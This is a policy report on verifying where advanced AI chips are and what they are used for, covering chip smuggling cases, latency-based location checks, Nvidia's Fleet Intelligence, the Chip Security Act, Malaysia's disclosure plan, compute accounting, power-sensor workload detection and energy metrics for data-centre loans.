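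Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China differ widely. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. A Financial Times investigation, mentioned by Transformer, traced $1 billion worth in three months. At $60,000 a chip, that would be about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year, compared with more than 225,000 a year in the larger estimate. Reporters presumably found only part of the trade, and the larger figure is also uncertain because smugglers try to hide what they ship. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the diversion uncovered so far was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

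US prosecutors have alleged large-scale chip smuggling. In November 2025 they brought charges over shipments to China allegedly routed through Thailand and Malaysia, according to an Asianet Newsable report based on a congressional committee's release. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. Charges reflect what prosecutors believe they can prove, so these totals do not yet measure how many chips were diverted.

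The same statement gives more detail on the investigation of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the US government blacklisted in November. The inquiry began after the Commerce Department's monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. During their on-site check that month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

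The two departments did not disclose what the agents found. They also announced no criminal charges against Megaspeed or Huang, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*. The public record therefore establishes that investigators suspected diversion and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company, but not that Megaspeed sent any chips to China.

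*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes a separate allegation, reported by the New York Times, that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese technology company Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore. If the report is right, those chips could have served a Chinese company without leaving Malaysia, and an inspector checking the racks against the shipping list would have found them all there.

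### Measuring distance by delay

Between inspections, a verifier can use the chips themselves to check where they are. Satellite positioning is unsuitable because its signals often cannot get through data-centre walls and can be faked, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an introductory paper from IAPS, favours a method that measures how long a message takes to travel to the chip and back.

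The verifier sets up a "landmark" server at a place it knows. The landmark starts a clock and sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation. It stops the clock when the signed reply arrives, then checks that the right chip answered. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message can have spent at most 5 of them travelling each way:

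5 ms × 200 km/ms = 1,000 km

A reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip belongs in Johor. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so such a reply shows that the chip is not there or in mainland China. A cautious verifier would allow for a radio link, in which signals travel at about 300 kilometres per millisecond. That widens the limit to 1,500 kilometres, which is still short of Hainan.

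Anything that slows the reply widens the limit. If computing the signature takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the true limit is 600 kilometres, but the verifier can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if it knows that no chip of this type signs faster. Indirect cable routes and busy networks cause the same problem. If a chip in Johor takes 40 milliseconds to reply, the landmark's measurement cannot rule out that the chip is 4,000 kilometres away in Shanghai.

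Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, since the operator could have delayed it. A sensible condition might require the operator to admit an inspector within two days if a chip replied too slowly, or not at all, for a week, but it would not treat one slow reply as a breach.

The right time limit depends on geography. Iran's coast is about 240 kilometres from the city of Abu Dhabi. To rule out Iran, a landmark in the city would need a reply within 2.4 milliseconds, or 1.6 if the verifier allows for radio links. A 10-millisecond limit that works well in Johor could not rule out Iran for the Emirati campus.

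Someone with physical access to a chip might also defeat a delay check by extracting the chip's secret key, putting the key in a decoy in Johor and running the real chip in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by its key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

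A landmark also can't reach a chip on a network with no outside connection, and the draft SL5 standard requires such a network for the most sensitive models. An inspector would have to check those chips in person. A quick reply doesn't show whose work a chip is doing, so chips that Speedmatrix ran for Alibaba in Johor would have passed the test.

### Tests and costs

Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated delay checks with Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google's cloud service. The demonstration shows that the method works on ordinary equipment, but not how well it would resist smugglers who had studied it or how many false alarms it would produce across thousands of sites.

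The method looks cheap. IAPS researchers estimated that updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million, and that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each a year, which comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is only about the price of 200 chips at $60,000 each. Renting existing servers, as in the demonstration, might cost less still, but the verifier would then have to trust the cloud company about where the servers are.

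The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared methods of location checking in a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The study found signal checks the cheapest option, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Infobae. The magazine also describes them as the hardest to evade. The cost finding is plausible because an inspector has to travel for every visit, while a landmark can repeat its check daily.

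### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that does part of this. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its free Fleet Intelligence tool, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia introduced the tool a year earlier to help customers monitor their chips. These neoclouds will now use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where they are.

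TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains how Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool works. A small program on each server reads operating data from the chips and sends that data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The source code is public, so customers can check what the program collects. On the two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the tool also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. It supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but without attestation, so a false report would be easier to produce for those chips.

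EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tracking software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during an audit or when the requirement begins. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which shows that customers can run it at scale but not whether it has ever caught a diverted chip.

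A smuggler would not install the program, so the useful signal is a chip that Nvidia sold to a neocloud and that has never reported or has stopped reporting. Nvidia can spot such a chip only if it compares the reports with its sales records, and BIS can do so only if Nvidia shares both.

### The argument over feasibility

The chip industry long argued that a legal requirement for such checks was premature. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill that would impose one. Its president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that costly and unproven features could undermine foreign customers' trust in American chips (SIA, 2026).

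Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, was more optimistic in private. He says its representatives' reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this" (interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). He added that they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm his account.

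Both statements could be accurate. Nvidia may be able to track its own chips while a smaller member of the association cannot, and software that locates an honest customer's chips may still fail against a smuggler. But after Nvidia's announcement in November, it is hard to argue that location reporting is infeasible in general. Six companies had already written to congressional leaders supporting the bill, arguing that better checks would bring faster export approvals and larger sales, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

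The objection that foreign buyers will distrust the chips is harder to dismiss. Chinese authorities have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain hidden controls, and Nvidia has denied that they contain a "kill switch". A delay check needs no such switch and does not expose a customer's data, but a foreign government may not believe this. Buyers could then turn to Huawei, although its chips are still well behind in quality and quantity.

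### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and House members introduced a matching bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). That version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment, rather than the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

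The department could choose signal checks, but the committee's definition also includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would study further safeguards. The duty applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so it would probably not cover already-installed chips that stay where they are.

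Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. The point is sound, though Rehman is a blogger without legal training. An operator with two weeks' warning could bring back chips it had lent to someone else. The verification also only has to work "to the maximum extent practicable", which leaves the department to decide how much is enough. The department could still write strict rules, with 24 hours' notice and random samples.

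The Chip Security Act became more likely to pass in November, as the Megaspeed investigation drew attention to Nvidia's customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes support from both parties for adding stricter chip controls to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The Senate's version already contained the Chip Security Act. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported, citing unnamed sources, that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the Act in the final text, and that he was the last leader whose agreement was needed. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill then, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

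Even if it becomes law, the Act would only help officials find out that a chip has moved, and would not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

### Malaysia's disclosure plan

The country where the chips are located can require information that the US government cannot. On 12 November 2026 Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's trade minister, said that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The government also wants to know where each data centre is and which companies are behind it. Johari said that some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Inspectors could check the number of chips in the racks against a register of imports.

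Electricity use is a much weaker check on that number. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips, which at 2 kilowatts each could draw about 20 megawatts. If the site draws 40 megawatts all month, it probably contains undeclared equipment. If it draws 12, the operator may have re-exported 4,000 chips, or some of the chips may be idle. The meter is therefore better at revealing extra chips than missing ones, but Johari is worried about missing ones. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* also points to differences in how much power chips draw in practice and to the lack of physical audits. Johari did not specify whether operators would have to provide serial numbers, which would make the register far more useful.

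The duty to declare GPUs will cover only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia's digital ministry expects to present a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. Malaysia already controls the export and transit of American AI chips, but its trade ministry does not yet have details of data centres' Chinese customers. Many operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and those that only provide space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

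The government has also changed its approach to Speedmatrix. Johari said on 12 November that he had no plans to investigate the company, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Later that month he said agencies were verifying the matter and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

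## Evidence of what the computers are used for

A verifier needs evidence of use, such as job logs or power readings, to find out whether a company renting a rack in Johor is working for Alibaba. Confirming that every licensed chip is still in its rack does not show this.

### Three separate claims

An operator reporting on its campus makes three claims. It names its customers and describes the kind of work they ran, such as training a model, answering questions with a finished model (inference) or forecasting the weather. It also claims, usually implicitly, that the chips did nothing else.

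Evidence that supports one claim about how the computers are used may not support another. Ownership papers don't show which programs a company runs, and a full record of its training run doesn't show what neighbouring chips were used for. The claim that no other programs ran is the hardest to support, because the operator must account for every chip, including the ones it describes as idle.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes between checking declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared ones. It deals with treaties between rival states, so it assumes a more determined cheat than most lenders will face. It proposes six largely independent layers of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.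 Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to get past all of them.

Whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology. A loan or licence can require the operator to let employees speak to the verifier in private and forbid it from punishing them for doing so. Secret work on thousands of chips would probably involve people who schedule jobs, run the network and handle the bills, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues point out that how well this works depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. If the operator's owner also oversees national security, an employee might have good reason to keep quiet.

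### Customer checks

Since November, chip suppliers have had to ask data centres how they check their customers. According to IAPS, a thorough check collects the customer's registration number, owners, subsidiaries, directors, intended use and the address of the computers. The operator or an auditor then compares the names against US lists of restricted companies, often using commercial software that maps chains of ownership.

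Suppose a Singapore company with two employees wants to rent 3,000 chips for "software testing". Its name is not on any list. The Singapore register shows a shareholder in Hong Kong, and the Hong Kong register shows a parent company in Shenzhen. Someone who checked only the Singapore register would miss the parent. The software would also miss it if its data were out of date, or if the Shenzhen company controlled the customer through a private contract instead of shares.

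The operator can also check whether the stated use fits the customer's business. For example, a two-person company rarely needs 3,000 chips to test software. IAPS rates this check as weak, because a buyer with enough money can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the demand. The operator also has a financial reason not to notice problems, and might tell its sales staff not to discuss intended use. BIS calls this practice self-blinding and forbids exporters from doing it. An independent auditor can look for such instructions and repeat a sample of the operator's checks.

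Even a customer check done honestly goes out of date, because a month later the customer may have changed owners, resold its chip time or taken on a Chinese client. The check only screens customers before a sale, so the verifier needs other records to follow what happens next.

### Logs and bills

A program called a scheduler assigns each job to particular chips and records the customer and the start and finish times. The billing system turns these records into invoices. IAPS proposes that cloud companies use both to report large customers' computing twice a year, with this formula:

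computing = peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reached. If nobody measured it, the verifier has to assume a figure, and the report will understate the work done by any customer whose programs run more efficiently than assumed.

The report should also give the largest number of chips each customer held at once, because the limit in the November chip rule counts capacity rather than total use. A customer that rents 757 H100s for a 720-hour month uses about 545,000 chip-hours, roughly the same as one that rents 10,000 H100s for two and a quarter days. If both are Chinese, only the second exceeds the limit.

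The operator writes these records and can alter them. It could delete a job, enter it under another customer's name or label it as maintenance. It could also pad an honest customer's job. If the job took 800 chip-hours and the log shows 1,000, the operator can use the other 200 for secret work. A verifier can make padding riskier by asking customers for their own copies of the invoices, since the operator would then need the customers' help to cheat.

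An honest operator may not know what its computers are used for. A landlord that supplies only space and power has no scheduler records. A cloud company that rents out whole servers knows which customer has them but usually not which programs are running. Neither can see whether a customer has also bought computing time at other sites, so IAPS suggests that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. G42 is developing its own framework for showing how customers use its chips.

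### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the chip-hours a campus could supply with the chip-hours its declared work accounts for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the operator keeps a record of what its chips did, the verifier checks the record, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden job.

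A campus with 100,000 chips supplies 72 million chip-hours in a 720-hour month. An illustrative register might look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' declared work | 60.0 million | Scheduler logs, invoices, re-run samples |
| Tests and maintenance | 2.5 million | Repair records |
| Idle time | 5.5 million | Power readings |
| Unexplained | 4.0 million | None |

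An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In the unexplained time, the chips could therefore have performed:

4,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The gap is less than 6% of the month's supply, but it equals about 5,600 chips running continuously and amounts to more than half of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose models. With B200s, which are more than twice as fast, the same gap would exceed the threshold in one month.

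The pattern of the missing hours matters as well as the total. Four million hours scattered across the campus in ten-minute pieces would be much less useful for a large training run than one block of 5,600 connected chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of training across separate groups of chips will weaken this distinction.

### How large a gap to tolerate

The parties can work backwards from the activity they want to rule out. Suppose a licence is meant to exclude a secret training run of 10²⁵ operations within a year. On H100s at 40% of peak speed, such a run takes:

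10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

The campus supplies 864 million chip-hours a year, so the licence could allow about 0.8% of them to go unexplained, or 580,000 chip-hours in an average month. The 4 million in the example would use up more than half of the year's allowance. A limit on the total over any twelve months is better than a monthly limit, because it allows a single month with a high unexplained total but not a series of them.

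An honest operator could struggle to stay within the 0.8% monthly allowance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Meta's published figures that one unexpected hardware failure occurs about every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the campus would have about 1,440 failures a month. If each one stopped 5,000 connected chips for ten minutes, the campus would lose 1.2 million chip-hours, twice the allowance. The operator can explain these hours if it records every failure. But a dishonest operator could record secret work as failures, so the verifier should compare the failure records with the repair and replacement records.

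The right tolerance depends on who needs the evidence. A bank that fears losing a tenant to a licensing problem might accept 5%. A government trying to exclude large training runs needs one closer to 0.8%. For some dangerous uses, no practical tolerance is small enough, because IAPS notes that weapons development may not need an unusually large amount of computing.

### Attestation while the chips are working

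Signed attestations can make the operator's logs more reliable. If the servers must regularly attest that they are running an approved scheduler, the operator can't secretly replace it with a version that leaves certain jobs out of the logs.

Attestation can also show what kind of work is running, if the work seldom changes. A company that serves one model to the public can have the serving program and the model file approved in advance. But a cloud company's customers load new code every hour, so a verifier would receive thousands of unfamiliar fingerprints. Each would prove that a particular program ran without revealing what it did.

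Confidential computing on graphics chips encrypts the work and supports attestation, but it has been difficult to use for the largest jobs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) reports that the technique did not yet work across several chips in April 2025. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this.

Commercial chip security generally doesn't cover physical attacks. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre's guards, but a verifier can't rely on them because they work for the company being checked. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state, so a contract that relies on attestation also needs seals, cameras and inspections.

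### What power sensors reveal

A power sensor outside the chip avoids this dependence on the operator's hardware and software. Training and inference draw power in different patterns, which a sensor clamped around the power cable can detect. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded an H200 running 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier identified training with 97% accuracy on families of models it had not seen. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when a light form of training was disguised by mixing it with other work, though a second test raised it to at least 98%.

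The chip's built-in counters provide similar information without adding overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but only 43% against the most effective disguise it tested. The operator also controls the machine that reports the counters and could falsify the readings.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one H200 GPU drew during permitted work, then flagged any current that looked different. The method therefore needs no examples of cheating to learn from. It caught all 188 episodes in which he alternated secret training with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

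An alarm in this test indicates only that the work was undeclared, and that work could be a weather forecast or a training run. The method also depends on honest reference recordings. Kimpson used 340 five-second recordings to set the alarm threshold. When he added 18 recordings of training to them, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training, and no alarm revealed the problem. A verifier therefore has to watch the operator make the recordings. It should also occasionally run training that closely resembles the permitted work, to confirm that the monitor still reacts.

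One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor performing like this one, would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, more than anyone could investigate. The experiment used one chip and a small model, and Kimpson did not test one sensor on several chips.

A meter for the whole site would be far easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the roughly once-a-second cycle in which chips calculate together and then exchange results. Two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs. With the best disguise, 13% of runs went undetected for a whole day, but in small-scale tests that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to train the model to the same quality.

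In these simulated power readings, one job used 90% of the site's power. In the example register, the unexplained hours are less than 6% of the total. The simulation treated smaller training jobs that together used 5% of the power as ordinary background, so a site meter might well miss a hidden run of that size.

Electricity use is an even less precise measure of the amount of work, because the energy needed for each operation varies. Suppose declared work could plausibly take between 1.0 and 1.2 joules per trillion operations. The operator runs it at 1.0 joules and uses the other 0.2 for secret work in a number format that needs only 0.5 joules per trillion. It can then run 0.4 trillion secret operations for every trillion it declares, and the meter reading will still be within the plausible range for the declared work.

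*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of these energy ranges on Nvidia's older A100. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the lower-energy format also runs faster. Under the tightest restrictions, which included a right for the verifier to re-run the declared work and learn its true energy use, the hidden work that a meter could not rule out fell to 5.9%. On the example campus, that would still be about 4.2 million chip-hours a month at peak speed, far above the 580,000 allowed. Power readings can expose a large false claim that chips are idle, but they can't enforce a 0.8% tolerance on their own.

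### Network taps

A network tap could also copy the data that chips exchange, and a verifier could compare it with the declared job. Baker and colleagues list analysing such data as an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler measure, which is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything else, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for efficient training across many groups.

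Cankaya and colleagues would instead place their taps at the edge of the campus. Their Secure Gateway Device, a design published in June 2026, would sit on every data link between the computers and the outside world. Nobody has built it, and they call it "conceptual for now".

When a model on the campus answers a user's question, the answer leaves in small units called packets, each with a header containing delivery information. An operator could hide messages in unused parts of the header or in the timing of the packets, so the device overwrites the free header fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. When a field needs a random number, the operator and the verifier generate it together, each committing to a number before seeing the other's, so neither can choose the result.

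The device then computes a hash of the packets' contents, which include the text of the answer. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change and can't be reversed to recover them. The device also hashes incoming questions. Only the hashes go to the verifier, through a separate optical fibre. A passive splitter on this fibre gives the operator a copy of the signal, so the operator can confirm that the verifier is receiving nothing else.

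The operator must keep the original questions and answers. Months later, the verifier can pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching records to a secure facility. Computers there re-run the work and hash the result. If the new hash matches the one the verifier picked, the declared model very probably produced that answer.

| Party | What it sees | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
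| Operator | All its own traffic and a copy of every hash | Which hashes the verifier will pick |
| Verifier | Hashes, their arrival times and the result of each check | Questions, answers and model weights |
| Secure facility | The selected records and whatever it needs to re-run them | The rest of the traffic |

The design assumes that guards, inspections or sensors have ruled out any other connection, including radio and signals sent through the power lines. It also assumes that the campus mainly answers outside customers' questions. The device makes it harder to get the results of secret work out of the campus, but it does not stop the work itself, and a result as short as a password could still escape.

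Ordinary answers are the largest remaining way for data to leak. Re-running a question doesn't always reproduce the original answer exactly, so the verifier has to allow small differences, and an operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that these differences can carry 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, the leak could reach 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is 40 times the 1-megabit limit in the earlier security-audit example. The leak would shrink if re-runs matched exactly, which is already possible on identical hardware and software if the operator also records how it grouped the questions.

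A demonstration device would probably cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components. Testing whether the whole system withstands a hostile operator would be harder than building the device.

### Sampling and re-running the work

The verifier can sample records as an inspector samples chips, instead of re-running everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is:

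1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. That chance is almost the same whether the campus has a million records or a trillion, which makes sampling attractive for a large site.

The formula works only if the operator can't predict which records will be sampled. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) treat this as a critical assumption in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, since a thief who knew which answers the verifier would check could hide stolen data in the others. Sampling is also poor at finding rare events. If one record in a billion is false, 3,200 checks have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of including it.

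Honest answers that fail to match when re-run also make falsified records harder to detect. If 0.1% of honest answers failed to match, 3,200 checks would produce about three failures, the same number as if an operator had falsified 0.1% of its records. The verifier needs a much lower rate of honest mismatches, or a statistical test that allows for them. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes such a test, which can run after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit.

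Re-running 3,200 chat answers takes little computing, but checking training takes much more. The operator can save copies of the model at intervals, and the verifier can re-run the steps between two copies to see whether they give the same result. Checking 1% of 60 million chip-hours this way would occupy more than 800 chips for the whole month. Those chips would need to be in a facility that both sides trust with the model and its training data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A bank and a borrower could probably agree on such a facility more easily than two rival governments could.

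### Chips with a built-in guarantee processor

The most ambitious proposal, by Petrie and colleagues, puts the verifier's checks next to the AI chip. A second chip, called a guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world and can read everything that goes in or out. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys, and the owners could also configure it to disable the AI chip permanently.

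The guarantee processors on a campus would combine their records and sign a summary, such as that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. The verifier would learn that this was true without seeing the exact number of operations, the model or the data. Anyone could inspect the design. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them.

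Petrie and colleagues expect strong physical security and sophisticated checks to take several years to develop, while Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. An early version might use a server's network card as the guarantee processor, with locks, seals and cameras instead of a special enclosure.

Even a perfect guarantee processor could verify only the computation, not its purpose. A program that searches software for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also describe an optional mode in which the processor blocks work that breaks a rule. Foreign buyers who already suspect that American chips contain a kill switch would presumably object to this mode, so a version that only verifies should be easier to sell.

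### What a contract can require in December 2026

In the table below, "available now" means the parties could write the method into a contract today. "Demonstrated" means researchers have tested it on real chips or models, and "proposed" means it exists only as a design or simulation.

| Method | Claim it supports | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and audits of them | Who the customer is | Available now |
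| Scheduler logs and invoices | Who used the chips, and for how long | Available now |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | All three claims | Available now |
| Attestation of approved software | What kind of work ran | Available now, without protection from physical attack |
| Compute accounting | Nothing undeclared ran | Available now with the operator's records, proposed with independent ones |
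| Re-running sampled answers | The declared work is real | Demonstrated; a jointly trusted facility is only proposed |
| The chip's own counters | What kind of work ran | Demonstrated |
| Current sensors on single chips | What kind of work ran, or that undeclared work ran | Demonstrated |
| Site-wide power meter | No large undeclared training run | Proposed, with simulated tests |
| Taps or speed limits between chips | No large undeclared training run | Proposed |
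| Secure Gateway Device | Results of undeclared work did not leave | Proposed |
| Guarantee processor | What kind of work ran, and nothing else | Proposed |

A contract that relies only on existing methods could probably expose a careless reseller or an operator hiding work on a third of its chips. It would be much less likely to catch a government-backed operator with loyal staff that hid work on 3% of its chips. The parties can prepare for better methods by leaving room for sensors and network taps during construction, when engineers can reach the cables without interrupting work.

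### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers have good reasons to resist these checks. Their questions may contain medical records or plans for a corporate takeover, and their model weights may be worth billions of dollars. Even a list of who rents how many chips is useful to competitors. An American agency acting as verifier could also learn from it which Emirati ministries use AI and how heavily.

Measurements can also reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out the structure of AI models from the magnetic signals that graphics chips give off, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's study of covert computing. A sensor fast enough to distinguish training from inference may therefore also help someone copy a model's design. A slow meter for the whole site gives both spies and verifiers less information.

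Exempting small customers from the rules would remove much of the conflict. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would exclude almost every ordinary business. An export licence has to cover smaller customers, because the November limit for Chinese companies is only 758 H100s. An independent auditor could read these customers' names and contracts and give the government only the totals and the suspicious cases. The government would have to trust the auditor, but it could repeat a few of the audits itself.

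A hash does not reliably protect confidential text if it covers only a few words, because the verifier can hash all likely phrases and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess a passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing longer passages solves the problem with almost no overhead.

The archive of original records is a bigger risk because it would contain every answer the campus gave, including those to customers who had been promised deletion. For 100,000 chips, the paper's deliberately high estimate is 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, a small sum for a campus worth billions. Deleting the records after 90 days would reduce the damage from a theft but prevent the verifier from checking anything older.

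The sampling exposes very little. At the assumed speed, the campus would produce about a trillion 500-token answers a month, and the verifier would select 3,200 of them. Customers' privacy therefore depends more on who guards the archive and how soon the operator deletes it.

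## Energy, carbon and water conditions

An electricity meter measures what an energy condition limits, although its readings are weak evidence of whose work a campus is doing. Conditions on energy and water should therefore be among the easiest to verify. How much they achieve depends on where the operator puts its meters and on what happens at the power stations that supply the campus.

### Three ratios

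Take a campus that draws 1,000 MW, of which its computing equipment uses 800 MW. Its power usage effectiveness (PUE) is:

1,000 ÷ 800 = 1.25

Cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment take the other 200 MW.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a site takes in for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment uses. Running constantly, this campus would use about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year for computing. At a WUE of 0.4, it would take in about 2.8 billion litres of water a year.

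To get the carbon emitted per unit of computing, one multiplies the PUE by the emissions from each kilowatt-hour supplied. An efficient gas-fired power station emits very roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour:

1.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of computing

Annual emissions come to 3.5 million tonnes. Improving the PUE to 1.15 would cut them by 8%. Switching to an electricity supply that emits 0.05 kilograms per kilowatt-hour would cut them by almost 90% without changing the cooling system. A loan that sets only a PUE target therefore does not address most of the emissions.

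### Where the meters sit

The EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) specifies where operators must measure energy. They measure total energy at every supply entering the site, including back-up generators, and computing energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the units that keep servers running when the grid fails. They must keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years. An auditor can use this record to check whether a PUE improved because engineers changed the cooling or because they moved a meter.

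A building's PUE depends on where the second meter measures IT power. If 125 MW enters the building, 100 MW leaves the uninterruptible power supplies and 97 MW reaches the racks, the PUE is 1.25 measured at the supplies' output and 1.29 measured at the racks. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a July 2026 draft that moves EU measurement to the racks. This would raise the PUE of an unchanged building, although the paper expects PUE figures to improve. A loan that runs through the change should specify which meter position applies.

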